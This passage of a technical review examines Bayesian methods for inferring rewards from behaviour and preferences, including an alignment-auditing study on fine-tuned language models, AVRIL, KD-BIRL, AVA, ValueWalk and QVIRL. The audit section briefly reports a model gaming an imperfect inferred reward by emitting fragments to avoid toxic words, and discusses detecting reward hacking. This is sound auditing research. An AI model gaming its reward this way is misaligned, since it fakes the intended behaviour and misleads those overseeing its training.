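Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular completion came from the fine-tuned model, given one completion from each model in unknown order. The original model's probabilities and Z(p) cancel, leaving the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1/κ. This likelihood is therefore exact if training has reached the optimum of the objective. Real training only approximates that optimum, so any accidental change of style counts as evidence about the reward.

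Bou and colleagues tested the method on models whose reward they knew. They fine-tuned open language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The prompts came from a collection of about 99,000, and the completions were about 20 tokens long. Before fine-tuning, the smaller models produced toxic completions for roughly 12% to 26% of a set of high-risk prompts. Afterwards, the rate was 2% or less for most of them.

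To infer the reward, they placed a Gaussian prior on the weights and used variational inference to fit a Gaussian posterior, with a separate variance for each weight and no correlations between weights. They divided the data into five equal batches and used the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next. The extended version repeated the test for helpfulness, with another reward model as the reference.

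| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUROC for single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error for single texts | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

The first row shows how often the inferred reward is higher for the fine-tuned model's completion. AUROC is a better test of whether the method found the true reward. For toxicity, it is the probability that a random non-toxic text gets a higher inferred reward than a random toxic one, so 0.5 is chance. The 8B model did well on this measure. Helpfulness was harder, and the larger model did almost no better.

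Bou and colleagues describe the predictions for pairs as well calibrated, but their figures are inconsistent. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and each wrongly ranked pair adds at least 0.25 to the sum before averaging. If 24.8% of pairs are wrong, the score must be at least 0.062, yet the reported score for the 1B toxicity model is 0.053. They rescaled the probabilities before checking calibration, which may explain the difference. If so, the accuracy and calibration results are based on different predictions.

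### Does a falling log-determinant mean less ambiguity?

The log-determinant in the last row of the table is the sum of the logarithms of all the weights' variances. Bou and colleagues use it to measure how much ambiguity remains in the reward. It fell in every round, which they take as direct evidence that the data were resolving the ambiguity. Their clearest comparison is for the 1B toxicity model, where one round of inference gave −196 and five sequential rounds gave −897.

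With exact Bayesian inference, splitting the data would make no difference, because the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of every pair, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The gap must therefore come from different data, from the variational approximation or from how long the optimisation ran. Bou and colleagues don't say whether the single round used all the pairs or only one batch. If it used one batch, the gap reflects the effect of five times as much data. If it used them all, the extra confidence from sequential updating has no basis in the data.

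The size of the gap favours the first explanation. The 1B model represents text with 2,048 numbers, so there are 2,048 weights. Across that many weights, a difference of 701 makes the typical variance 29% smaller. If the prior variance was 1, the data raised the typical precision (the inverse of the variance) by 0.10 in the single round and by 0.55 over five rounds, roughly what five times as much data would do. This is not conclusive, because the single round ranked slightly more pairs correctly, 76.0% against 75.2%. The sequential version also had five times as many optimiser steps, since the optimiser took 3,000 per round.

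Comparing the log-determinants of different models is also misleading, because larger models have more weights to sum over. With the same prior variance of 1, a typical weight among the 8B model's 4,096 has a posterior variance of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the 1B model. The 8B model's reward is less certain per weight, although Bou and colleagues read its lower log-determinant as a sign of better identifiability.

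A more basic problem is that the log-determinant has to fall. The logarithm of the Bradley–Terry likelihood is concave in the weights, so at the optimum of the variational objective, a new pair can never increase a variance. Suppose a weight has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, β is 1, and two completions differ by 1 in the corresponding feature. One comparison reduces the variance to about 0.83, whichever completion is labelled better. Even random labels would make the log-determinant fall. Bou and colleagues propose treating any increase as a warning of conflicting data, but with this likelihood an increase could only mean that the optimisation had not converged.

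Ignoring the correlations exaggerates the certainty further. If two features always take the same value, the data can determine only the sum of their weights, and any split of that sum fits equally well. With a prior variance of 1 and enough data to add 100 to the precision of each weight, the true variance of each is 0.50, but the uncorrelated approximation gives 0.01. The audit would therefore miss the ambiguity it is meant to detect.

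### Uncertainty and reward hacking in the audit

The variances are still useful for spotting unusual text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and tried to detect the affected completions. The variance of the inferred reward detected them with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the mean reward and close to chance for a toxicity classifier.

They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a completion's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the algebra. With uncorrelated weights, the variance of the reward is Σ_i σ_i² φ_i(o)², where σ_i² is the variance of weight i. The features are standardised, so this is a weighted squared distance from the average training text. It would correlate strongly with distance even under the prior, before the learner had seen any pairs. The method can therefore flag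 unfamiliar inputs, but it is not good at identifying which familiar inputs have a doubtful reward.

In the last stage, Bou and colleagues used the posterior mean as the reward for a new fine-tuning run. With the posterior from the first round, the 1B model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And" or breaking off. With posteriors from the second round onwards, the completions were fluent and on topic, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

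This is the study's most practical result because it shows that a reward inferred from behaviour can train another model. Bou and colleagues attribute the early failure to a reward that was still poorly identified. But the fine-tuning used only the mean and ignored the variances, so the later rewards may have worked better simply because they were based on more data. Comparing a reward inferred from one batch with a reward inferred from all five together, each in a single round, would separate the benefit of more data from that of sequential updating.

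Auditing a deployed model would also be harder. The final check compares the new training run with one that used the true reward, which a real auditor would not know. The method needs completions from the model as it was before fine-tuning, and a sum of frozen features may be unable to express a complicated objective.

### Is this still inverse reinforcement learning?

In Russell's formulation, the learner infers what an agent is optimising from its behaviour and a model of its environment. Bayesian REX doesn't need the model or an agent that optimises anything. It learns from the judgement of whoever ranked the trajectories, and random trajectories were good enough on the grids. Bıyık and colleagues present their method as an alternative to IRL. They note that people often can't operate a robot with many joints well enough to demonstrate a task, and that people may prefer an autonomous car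 to drive more timidly than they do. In such cases, a comparison is better evidence of what someone wants than a demonstration.

Brown and Niekum called Bayesian REX the first deep Bayesian IRL algorithm for complex visual control. The 2020 paper more often calls it Bayesian reward learning and uses "Bayesian IRL" for the competing method. The newer name is more accurate, although both methods produce a posterior over a sequential task's rewards that a user can plan with.

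*The Alignment Auditor* is closer to Russell's problem, because it infers a reward from what a trained model does. It avoids planning by assuming that each decision has no later consequences, which is reasonable for a 20-token completion but not for a long conversation or a task with many steps. An assistant might ask a clarifying question because the reply will help it give a better answer, but a one-step model would infer that the assistant finds questions rewarding in themselves. To tell these reasons apart, the learner has to consider what the assistant expected to happen next.

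Some work on language models still treats reasoning as a sequence of decisions. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an adversarial method to infer a reward for the intermediate steps of an expert's written reasoning. An early step may then matter because of the later steps it leads to, as in the original inverse reinforcement learning problem.

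## 2021 to 2025: approximate posteriors learned by neural networks and density estimates

Comparisons remove the need for planning, but they aren't always available. Hospital records contain the treatments that doctors chose, but no rankings of one patient's care against another's. The transition probabilities are also unknown, and researchers can't test a partly trained policy on patients. Chan and van der Schaar designed Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL) for this offline setting, in which the learner has only a log of states and actions.

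Chan and van der Schaar criticized earlier Bayesian methods for representing the reward as a weighted sum of hand-made features, requiring a finite number of states, and running a planner for every sampled reward. The first criticism is a little unfair, because the 2007 method could give every state its own reward, though this is feasible only in small problems. GPIRL had already allowed nonlinear rewards and Bayesian REX had avoided planning, but Chan and van der Schaar wanted to remove all three restrictions without needing more data.

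### The evidence lower bound and its difficult term

AVRIL represents the posterior by a neural network that takes a state, or a state and an action, and returns the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the reward there. Training should bring this distribution, q, as close as possible to the true posterior. Applying Bayes' rule to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two and rearranging gives

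log P(D) = E_q[log P(D|R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ P(R)) + KL(q(R) ‖ P(R|D))

The left-hand side doesn't depend on q, and the last term is never negative. The other two terms therefore form a lower bound on log P(D), and raising this bound by changing q reduces the divergence from the posterior by the same amount.

The divergence from the prior is easy to calculate. If the prior on a reward is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and q has mean m and variance v, it is ½(m² + v − 1 − log v). The difficulty lies in the expected log-likelihood:

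E_q Σ_(s,a)∈D log [ exp(βQ_R(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ_R(s,b)) ]

Q_R denotes the Q-values for the reward R. Improving q by gradient steps requires the derivative of these Q-values with respect to the reward. Choi and Kim could calculate this in a small MDP with known transitions. If a second neural network has to learn the Q-values, the program must differentiate through that network's whole training run, possibly a huge number of updates, and repeat this for each sampled reward.

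### Two networks trained together

Chan and van der Schaar replaced the Q-values of all the possible rewards with those of a single network, Q_θ, and trained it at the same time as the reward network. For each observed step from (s,a) to (s′,a′), the Q-network implies a reward:

δ = Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s′,a′)

Li and Burdick had used the same kind of subtraction to calculate rewards from values. AVRIL keeps a separate distribution over rewards and requires the implied reward to be reasonably probable under it. The complete objective, which the program maximises, is

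Σ_D [ log( exp(βQ_θ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ_θ(s,b)) ) − KL(q(R(s,a)) ‖ P(R(s,a))) + λ log q(δ) ]

The last term is a soft Bellman constraint, which penalises violations instead of forbidding them and is unrelated to the soft Bellman backup of maximum-entropy IRL. The weight λ sets how strictly the two networks must agree. Both networks learn by gradient steps on small batches of data, so training takes minutes. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that it is faster than MCMC by a factor of roughly the number of samples a chain would need.

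The first term alone is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's actions without inferring a reward. A cloned network's scores for the actions in a state can all shift by the same amount without changing its predictions. The Bellman constraint makes this shift matter, because the scores must also serve as Q-values and be consistent with those of the next state. With a standard Gaussian prior, the objective also penalises the square of the implied reward. Chan and van der Schaar call this a sparsity regulariser, although a Gaussian prior, unlike a Laplace one, doesn't push most rewards to zero.

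The constraint uses the action a′ that the expert took next, not the best action available. The Q-values therefore describe the expert's behaviour, including any mistakes, and match Q* only if the expert is close to optimal.

### Intensive care and three control tasks

The main experiment used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, with their condition and treatment recorded once a day. In one task, the learner predicted whether doctors put the patient on a ventilator. In the other, it predicted whether they chose ventilation, antibiotics, both or neither. Chan and van der Schaar compared the predictions with doctors' decisions for patients outside the training data.

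AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision in both tasks. Three of the competing methods correctly predicted between 86.9% and 87.9% of the ventilator decisions and between 68.3% and 71.0% of the four-way decisions. One competitor had a slightly higher AUROC than AVRIL on ventilation, 0.920 against 0.917.

These scores show that AVRIL imitates doctors well, but they don't test its posterior over rewards. The predictions come from the Q-network, so they don't use the mean or variance of the reward. The same test works for behavioural cloning, which doesn't learn a reward.

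A further test did use the reward. Chan and van der Schaar treated the learned reward as the true one and trained a new Q-network on it, still offline. The new network's AUROC on ventilation was 0.904, slightly below AVRIL's own, so the reward had captured much of what mattered for the decision. The learned reward also looked medically sensible. The reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose sharply as blood oxygen fell below the unit's average, and in a simpler linear version, blood pressure had the largest effect on how good a state was. The doctors' true rewards are unknown, so these results don't show how far the estimates might be wrong.

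The control tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-jointed pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The learners received 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories from a pool of 1,000, thinned to every 20th step in the first two tasks and every fifth step in the third. Chan and van der Schaar ran each learned policy for 300 episodes and repeated the whole procedure ten times. AVRIL's policy, which again came from its Q-network, reached the demonstrator's level in all three tasks, although some specialised imitation methods did so with fewer trajectories.

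Only a small gridworld experiment examined the variance. The standard deviation of the reward was high in cells the expert had rarely or never visited and low elsewhere. This helps identify unfamiliar states, but an accurate posterior should also distinguish between visited states. The expert in the corridor passes through cell 2 on the way to cell 3, and this leaves the reward of cell 2 almost as uncertain as before.

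*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out a related problem. AVRIL doesn't learn that a hazard is bad if no demonstration enters it, because it has no model of where the expert's other possible actions would have led. A method that plans with known transitions can treat a detour as evidence that the hazard is bad.

### Where the variance goes

In the earlier example with destinations A and B, the rewards (1, 0) and (2, 1) explain every trip to A equally well but imply different Q-values. Staying in A forever is worth 10 under the first and 20 under the second. A posterior that includes both rewards must therefore include both sets of Q-values, but AVRIL's Q-network can represent only one. If it learns a value of 10 for staying in A, the implied reward is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, and the constraint keeps the reward distribution for A near 1. A reward of 2 becomes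 improbable, even though the demonstrations provide no evidence against it.

Chan and van der Schaar call joint training "theoretically suspect" because each set of Q-values belongs to a single reward, so one Q-function cannot reflect a whole distribution. They hoped it could reflect the expected reward. That may be good enough for the policy, but it makes the posterior worse. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the spread of the rewards should include uncertainty about which policy is optimal, and that a single Q-function removes this uncertainty.

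AVRIL's objective shows what the remaining variance measures. In the lower bound, q appears in the likelihood, so rewards that explain the demonstrations raise the bound. In AVRIL's objective, the likelihood contains only Q_θ, so the demonstrations influence q only through the implied reward δ, with a strength set by λ. Suppose the Q-network implies a reward of 1 for some step, the prior is a standard Gaussian, and the reward network is flexible enough to treat the step separately. Maximising the terms that contain m and v then gives the following results.

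| λ | Mean of the reward | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 0 |

When λ is very small, the reward distribution stays at the prior whatever the expert did, and the Q-network does plain behavioural cloning. When λ is 1 or more, narrowing the distribution around the implied reward improves the constraint term at least as much as it worsens the prior term, so the variance shrinks to zero, leaving a single reward. In a real network, states share parameters, which blurs the threshold, but *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the same two extremes, and later comparisons with sampled posteriors confirmed that AVRIL is overconfident. λ does not appear in Bayes' rule, so no value in between is correct in principle.

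More data doesn't correct the variance either. The printed objective includes the divergence from the prior once for every observed step. If the log contained each demonstration ten times, every term would be ten times as large and the best variance would stay the same. Bayes' rule applies the prior only once, so the posterior narrows as evidence accumulates.

Random transitions can instead inflate the variance. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 5 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the implied reward is −4 after the first outcome and 5 after the second, although the true reward is always 0.5. The reward network has to cover both values, so randomness in the environment appears as uncertainty about what the expert wants.

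### Planning in advance

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the sampling of rewards but moved all the planning to the start. Their method, KD-BIRL, works as follows:

1. Choose k training rewards spread evenly over the space of possible rewards.
2. Find an optimal policy for each one and record what an agent following it does.
3. To judge a new candidate reward, look up how often agents with similar rewards were in the expert's state and took the expert's action.
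4. Use this estimate as the likelihood in an MCMC sampler.

The estimate in step 3 is a conditional kernel density. For m recorded samples (s_j, a_j, R_j), it is

P̂(s,a|R) = Σ_j K(d_s/h) K′(d_r/h′) / Σ_j K′(d_r/h′)

where d_s is the distance between (s,a) and (s_j,a_j), and d_r is the distance between R and R_j. The kernels K and K′ fall from 1 towards 0 as the distances grow, and the bandwidths h and h′ set how quickly.

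Suppose two training rewards are at distances of 0.5 and 1 from the candidate reward. With the kernel exp(−x²) and a bandwidth of 1, their weights are 0.78 and 0.37, or 68% and 32% of the total. If the first reward's agent made the observed choice in 9% of its samples and the second's did so in 3%, the sampler estimates the choice's probability under the candidate as 7.1%, without planning for the candidate.

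Unlike the likelihood in the 2007 model, this one covers the state as well as the action, so the states where the expert spends time count as evidence along with the actions chosen there. This adds information, but it misleads the learner if the expert started from different states than the training agents. The likelihood also has no β. The training agents plan optimally, so the kernel smoothing has to allow for the expert's mistakes.

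### What this saves, and for how many dimensions

If each planning run takes three hours, planning for 100 training rewards takes 12.5 days, while a chain of 10,000 steps that plans at each one takes 3.4 years. The 100 runs don't depend on each other, so 100 machines could finish them in three hours. The same training data can be reused for any later expert in the same environment. A program can calculate once how closely each training agent's choices resemble the expert's, so the sampler then only compares rewards.

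The saving depends on having training rewards near every candidate that matters. Trying only two values for each state's reward takes 16 planning runs on a grid of four cells, but about 34 million on a grid of 25. Choosing the training rewards at random doesn't help much, because in many dimensions almost all of them are about equally far from any candidate. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two reward functions has a standard deviation of 84% of its mean with two states, but only 12% with 100. A wide bandwidth then gives all the training rewards nearly the same weight, so the likelihood hardly depends on the candidate, while a narrow bandwidth makes the likelihood depend on whichever training reward is closest.

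Mandyam and colleagues therefore describe large problems by a few features and infer only the features' weights, which brings back the restriction to linear rewards that AVRIL had removed. They also suggest other density estimators, which in a later version of the paper include diffusion models and Gaussian processes.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that with unlimited training data and demonstrations, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true one. The theorem gives no rate for this convergence, and it doesn't identify the true reward within that group. They contrast this with the 2007 formula, which they regard as a loss function used in place of a likelihood. This objection applies only to the formula without its normaliser.

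### Experiments with KD-BIRL

On a grid of four cells with a reward of 1 in one of them, samples from KD-BIRL and from the 2007 method lay closer to the true reward than those from AVRIL. Closeness to the true reward doesn't fully test a posterior, because it doesn't show whether the posterior's spread is right. An optimal agent would behave the same way if the reward in that cell were 0.5, so an accurate posterior under a uniform prior would give both rewards the same density.

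Mandyam and colleagues compared policy loss with the number of planning runs on a 16-cell grid. KD-BIRL reached a lower loss than the 2007 method with fewer runs, partly because, as they acknowledge, they allowed too few runs for the older sampler to converge. They counted AVRIL's training as a single run, and its loss stayed higher. In the grid tests they set AVRIL's two additional parameters to 1, which may have been a poor choice because the method is so sensitive to its settings.

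KD-BIRL became less accurate with 25 cells. The posterior mean still led to the right behaviour, but it was clearly wrong in two cells. With 100 cells, Mandyam and colleagues used each cell's two coordinates as features, and the method recovered the signs and relative sizes of the weights. In one of the two cases, the true weights were both 1 and the prior was centred on 0.5, so the centre of the prior already had the correct signs and relative sizes.

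The largest test used a sepsis treatment simulator based on MIMIC-III, with 46 measurements per patient and 25 possible treatments. Mandyam and colleagues left out the 2007 method because it would have taken too long. When the reward depended on three known organ-failure scores, KD-BIRL's losses were closer to zero than AVRIL's. The team then replaced those scores with three features found by an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input. The table gives the average policy loss and its standard deviation for five sets of true weights.

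| True weights | KD-BIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5.51 ± 1.55 | 5.64 ± 1.20 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 8.58 ± 2.30 | 9.41 ± 2.23 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 14.45 ± 3.09 | 13.25 ± 3.25 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 21.95 ± 4.85 | 27.55 ± 6.49 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 19.15 ± 7.58 | 19.41 ± 8.30 |

KD-BIRL did better in four of the five cases, but the difference was large in only one. The two columns also measure different things, because Mandyam and colleagues sampled 50 rewards for KD-BIRL and trained an agent on each, but ran AVRIL's own policy 50 times. The comparison therefore shows that policies trained on KD-BIRL's rewards do about as well as AVRIL's imitation policy, or somewhat better, but it doesn't test AVRIL's reward posterior.

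KD-BIRL can't be used for AVRIL's original task either. It needs behaviour from many agents whose rewards are known, and hospital records can't provide that, although a simulator can. Mandyam and colleagues note that using hospital records would at least require linking each decision to the clinician who made it.

### AVRIL for language models

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, applied AVRIL's objective to text. *The Alignment Auditor* treats a whole response as one decision, but their method treats every token (a word or part of a word) as an action. The state is the text so far, and adding a token fully determines the next state, which removes the problem of random transitions. The method gives each token its own reward and can learn from comparisons or from good examples alone.

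AVA-d, the version for examples, sums AVRIL's three terms over all tokens. Its likelihood term is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts. A single language model has one output layer for the Q-values of the possible next tokens and another for the mean and standard deviation of the reward.

To make use of a pretrained model, Cai and colleagues derive the Q-values from its probabilities for the next token. The implied reward of a token then becomes

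δ = log p(this token) − γ log p(next token)

where p is a rescaled version of the model's probabilities. If a token with probability 0.9 precedes one with probability 0.1 and γ is 0.9, its implied reward is 1.97. With the probabilities reversed, it is −2.21. A token thus earns more when the next one is surprising, which has no obvious connection with what people value. In AVRIL, the overall level of the Q-values in a state can represent how good that state is in the long run. Probabilities have to add up to 1, which fixes the level and leaves no room for this information.

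The version for comparisons, AVA-p, also lowers the probability of the rejected response. The derivation gives the term log(1 − P), where P is the probability of the rejected text, but the training objective uses −log P. For a response of 50 tokens with an average probability of 0.1 each, P is about 10^−50. The original term is practically zero and can't improve, while its replacement is 115 and can grow without limit. AVA-p therefore does not maximise the bound from which Cai and colleagues derived it. An extra term rewards the model for giving the chosen response a higher final reward than the rejected one, much as the Bradley–Terry model does.

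### Results for AVA

Cai and colleagues trained small reward models, based on GPT-2 and BART, on human judgements of harmlessness, helpfulness and the quality of summaries. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model gave the chosen response the higher reward. Preference Transformer is an earlier method that also assigns rewards to intermediate steps.

| Task and model | Bradley–Terry | Preference Transformer | AVA-p | AVA-d |
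|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, GPT-2 | 70.02 | 70.26 | 70.27 | 70.54 |
| Harmless, BART | 68.96 | 71.32 | 72.30 | 70.36 |
| Helpful, GPT-2 | 69.39 | 71.37 | 72.37 | 69.75 |
| Helpful, BART | 67.56 | 72.37 | 74.84 | 69.15 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 | 59.27 | 59.31 | 61.79 | 62.06 |
| Summaries, BART | 59.27 | 56.91 | 64.31 | 59.00 |

AVA-p outperformed both earlier methods in every comparison, by 0.01 to 5.04 percentage points. AVA-d's results would be more remarkable because it saw only the chosen responses, but five of its six values match, to two decimal places, those of a variant of AVA-p that still compares the rewards of chosen and rejected responses. Another pair of variants also matches in five of six values. Different objectives are unlikely to produce such matches, so the table may contain errors, and it is hard to tell which part of the method helps.

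The gains mostly shrank when Cai and colleagues used the rewards to fine-tune Llama-2-7b-chat, a larger language model. Against a model trained with the Bradley–Terry reward, the AVA-p model won 9.2% of the comparisons on harmlessness and lost 9.1%, with the rest tied. It won 1.8% and lost 1.0% on helpfulness, and won 18.5% and lost 15.2% on summaries. Cai and colleagues also used AVA-p to train the language model directly, without a separate round of reinforcement learning. Against direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard method of this kind, it won 44.9% and lost 44.1% on summaries, and the margins on harmlessness and helpfulness were just as narrow.

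AVA-d's advantage over supervised fine-tuning was larger on general instructions, with 58.1% wins and 34.7% losses, than on mathematics, with 47.0% wins and 43.3% losses. Cai and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

They interpret the results as a sign of less reward hacking, but they did not measure reward hacking directly or use the standard deviation of the reward, which could help detect it. Fine-tuning maximises only the mean reward, and no experiment checks whether a large standard deviation goes with a wrong reward. Like AVRIL, AVA has a single set of Q-values, so its standard deviations would probably be as unreliable as AVRIL's.

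## 2024 to 2026: inference over action values

AVRIL trains quickly because it keeps a single set of Q-values, but a single set can't represent rewards that imply different values. Ondrej Bajgar and colleagues have since developed ValueWalk and QVIRL, which put a distribution over the Q-values and calculate the reward that corresponds to each possible set. Both methods avoid planning for candidate rewards and keep the uncertainty that AVRIL discards.

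### One subtraction instead of a planning run

Rearranging the Bellman equation for Q* gives

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

In the example with destinations A and B and the reward (1, 0), the action leading to A has a Q*-value of 9, and A is worth 10. The reward in s0 is therefore 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Staying in A has a Q*-value of 10, so the reward there is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. The program doesn't need to iterate, because it already has every value on the right-hand side. For a whole MDP, the calculation takes about as long as one sweep of value iteration.

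Li and Burdick had used this step in 2017 to calculate rewards from state values. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) based an imitation method on it, replacing the ordinary maximum with the soft maximum. They proved that, for a fixed policy, every reward function corresponds to exactly one set of Q-values and vice versa, so a program can search over whichever is more convenient. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) uses the same substitution to learn Q-values from people's preference comparisons without a separate reward network.

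IQ-Learn returns a single Q-function. With 20 demonstrations per game, it matched the expert's score in Space Invaders and came close in Pong and Breakout. On a simulated hopping robot, the rewards it implied had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But Garg and colleagues warn that these rewards depend on the environment's transitions, which makes them hard to reuse in other environments.

Many sets of Q-values predict the same choices, so the demonstrations don't determine the reward, despite the one-to-one correspondence between Q-values and rewards. If the value of staying in A rises from 10 to 20 while the Q-values in s0 remain 9 and 0, the expert's choices in s0 don't change, but the implied reward in A becomes 2 and the reward for the step to A becomes −9. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that IQ-Learn's objective, without its penalty on large rewards,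 stays the same if the Q-values of all actions in a state rise by the same amount. To resolve this ambiguity, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) adds a normalisation, an extra condition that selects one reward. A Bayesian method can instead keep all the possible rewards and weight them by the prior.

### ValueWalk

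In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues run the MCMC walk through Q-values. For a finite MDP with known transitions, each step of ValueWalk works as follows:

1. Propose a Q-value for every state and action.
2. Find the best action in each state. Build the matrix P̄, which contains the probability of moving from each state-action pair to each next state and the best action there.
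3. Calculate the rewards, R = (I − γP̄)Q.
4. Evaluate the prior at R and the softmax likelihood at Q.
5. Accept or reject Q and R together.

The prior describes rewards, but the walk moves through Q-values, so the program has to convert one density into the other:

p_Q(Q) = p_R(R) det(I − γP̄)

The determinant accounts for the difference in scale between rewards and values. Staying in A forever is worth ten times the reward there. If the reward is uniform between 0 and 1, with a density of 1, the value is uniform between 0 and 10, with a density of 0.1. The determinant for this one state is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

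Since the determinant depends only on which actions are best, the program can store it until the best policy changes. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples, but this won't hold for every problem. In the corridor, the determinant is 0.1 if the best policy always steps right and 0.01 if it stays in cell 1 but steps right from cell 2. Without the determinant, rewards that make the second policy best would get ten times too much weight relative to those that make the first best. The error would be hard to notice when the demonstrations leave little doubt about the best policy.

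Replacing the choice of the best action in step 2 with a softmax makes every step of the calculation differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This made it much faster than PolicyWalk in the timings on larger grids. Bajgar and colleagues prove that if the walk over Q-values satisfies detailed balance, so does the accompanying walk over rewards. Detailed balance means that, in the long run, moves between any two points are equally frequent in both directions, which makes the posterior a stationary distribution of the walk.

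The number of values has to match the number of unknown rewards, so when the reward depends only on the state, ValueWalk samples one value per state instead of one per state-action pair. If the transition probabilities are unknown, it can sample them along with the Q-values, using the observed transitions as further evidence.

For continuous states, a neural network represents the Q-function, and the walk moves through the network's weights. The program calculates rewards at a chosen set of points and compares them with a Gaussian-process prior. To calculate each reward, it can average over several simulated next states or, if it has only a log of behaviour, use the recorded next state.

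This version drops the determinant because the weights don't correspond one-to-one with the rewards at those points. Different weights can produce the same rewards, so the network's structure, along with the user's chosen prior, influences which rewards are probable. The convergence proof covers only the finite version.

### What the samples revealed about AVRIL

Bajgar and colleagues checked ValueWalk against PolicyWalk on a nine-cell grid. One corner ended the episode with a reward of 10, and the cell beside it was a hazard with a reward of −30. Both methods received the same 50 demonstration steps. ValueWalk produced 1,000 samples and PolicyWalk produced a million. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of two samples, gave a p-value above 0.2 for each of the nine rewards.

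The test compares one reward at a time, so it doesn't check the relationships between rewards, which were important here. The samples included mildly negative rewards for the goal, but only together with negative rewards elsewhere, because the expert might have gone to the corner to escape something worse. In nearly all the samples, the hazard had a lower reward than the two cells below it, which explains why the expert took a detour. Some of these relationships had sharp edges that a Gaussian distribution can't reproduce.

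AVRIL's posterior for the same grid was much narrower and gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the hazard. AVRIL also failed to identify the hazard, which no demonstration had entered. Bajgar and colleagues therefore built a version of AVRIL that uses the transition probabilities, and it learned that the hazard was bad.

AVRIL was still overconfident when given the transitions. In a similar nine-cell test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues again supplied them and set λ, which ties AVRIL's rewards to its Q-values, to 0.2. In five cells, the standard deviation of the reward was below 0.2, when it should have been between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to below 0.001 in eight cells, and lowering λ to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

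### Control tasks

Bajgar and colleagues then repeated AVRIL's tests on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, using the same pool of demonstrations and giving the learner no simulator. ValueWalk's apprentice picked the action with the highest median Q-value across the samples. It approached the expert's performance with fewer trajectories than AVRIL needed, although the two methods did about equally well with 15 trajectories.

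Each method was also tested on how well it predicted the expert's actions in 100 held-out trajectories. ValueWalk's predictions became more accurate and more certain as it received more demonstrations. AVRIL's accuracy improved consistently only in LunarLander, where its average log-probability started at about −10. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 for the expert's action, compared with 0.25 for guessing among the four actions. AVRIL had apparently overfitted to its few demonstrations.

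Training ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, mostly on a graphics processor, while AVRIL took one to five minutes. ValueWalk's networks were tiny, with a single layer of eight units for CartPole and two layers of 24 for LunarLander. Once trained, the apprentice needed less than a millisecond per decision. Bajgar and colleagues think the method is mainly useful for checking faster approximations and finding out what shape of distribution a variational method should assume.

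### QVIRL: a Gaussian distribution over Q-values

Two years later, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues developed such a variational method. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in the Reinforcement Learning Journal in 2026, introduces QVIRL, which replaces the random walk with a fitted Gaussian distribution over Q-values. For each state-action pair, a neural network returns a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. The covariance between two Q-values is

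Cov(Q_i, Q_j) = σ_i σ_j k(e_i, e_j)

where σ is the standard deviation, e the embedding and k a Gaussian-process kernel. In continuous spaces the result is a Gaussian process, with a network that learns which states and actions are similar.

The A/B example shows why the covariance matters. If the rewards (1, 0) and (2, 1) are equally likely, the Q-values in s0 are either 9 and 0 or 18 and 9. Each has a standard deviation of 4.5, but they rise and fall together, so their difference is always 9. With β at 0.2, the expert goes to A with probability 0.86. A model that treated the two Q-values as independent would predict about 0.81. Training would then improve the prediction by shrinking the standard deviations, removing uncertainty that the demonstrations haven't resolved.

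### The maximum of several uncertain values

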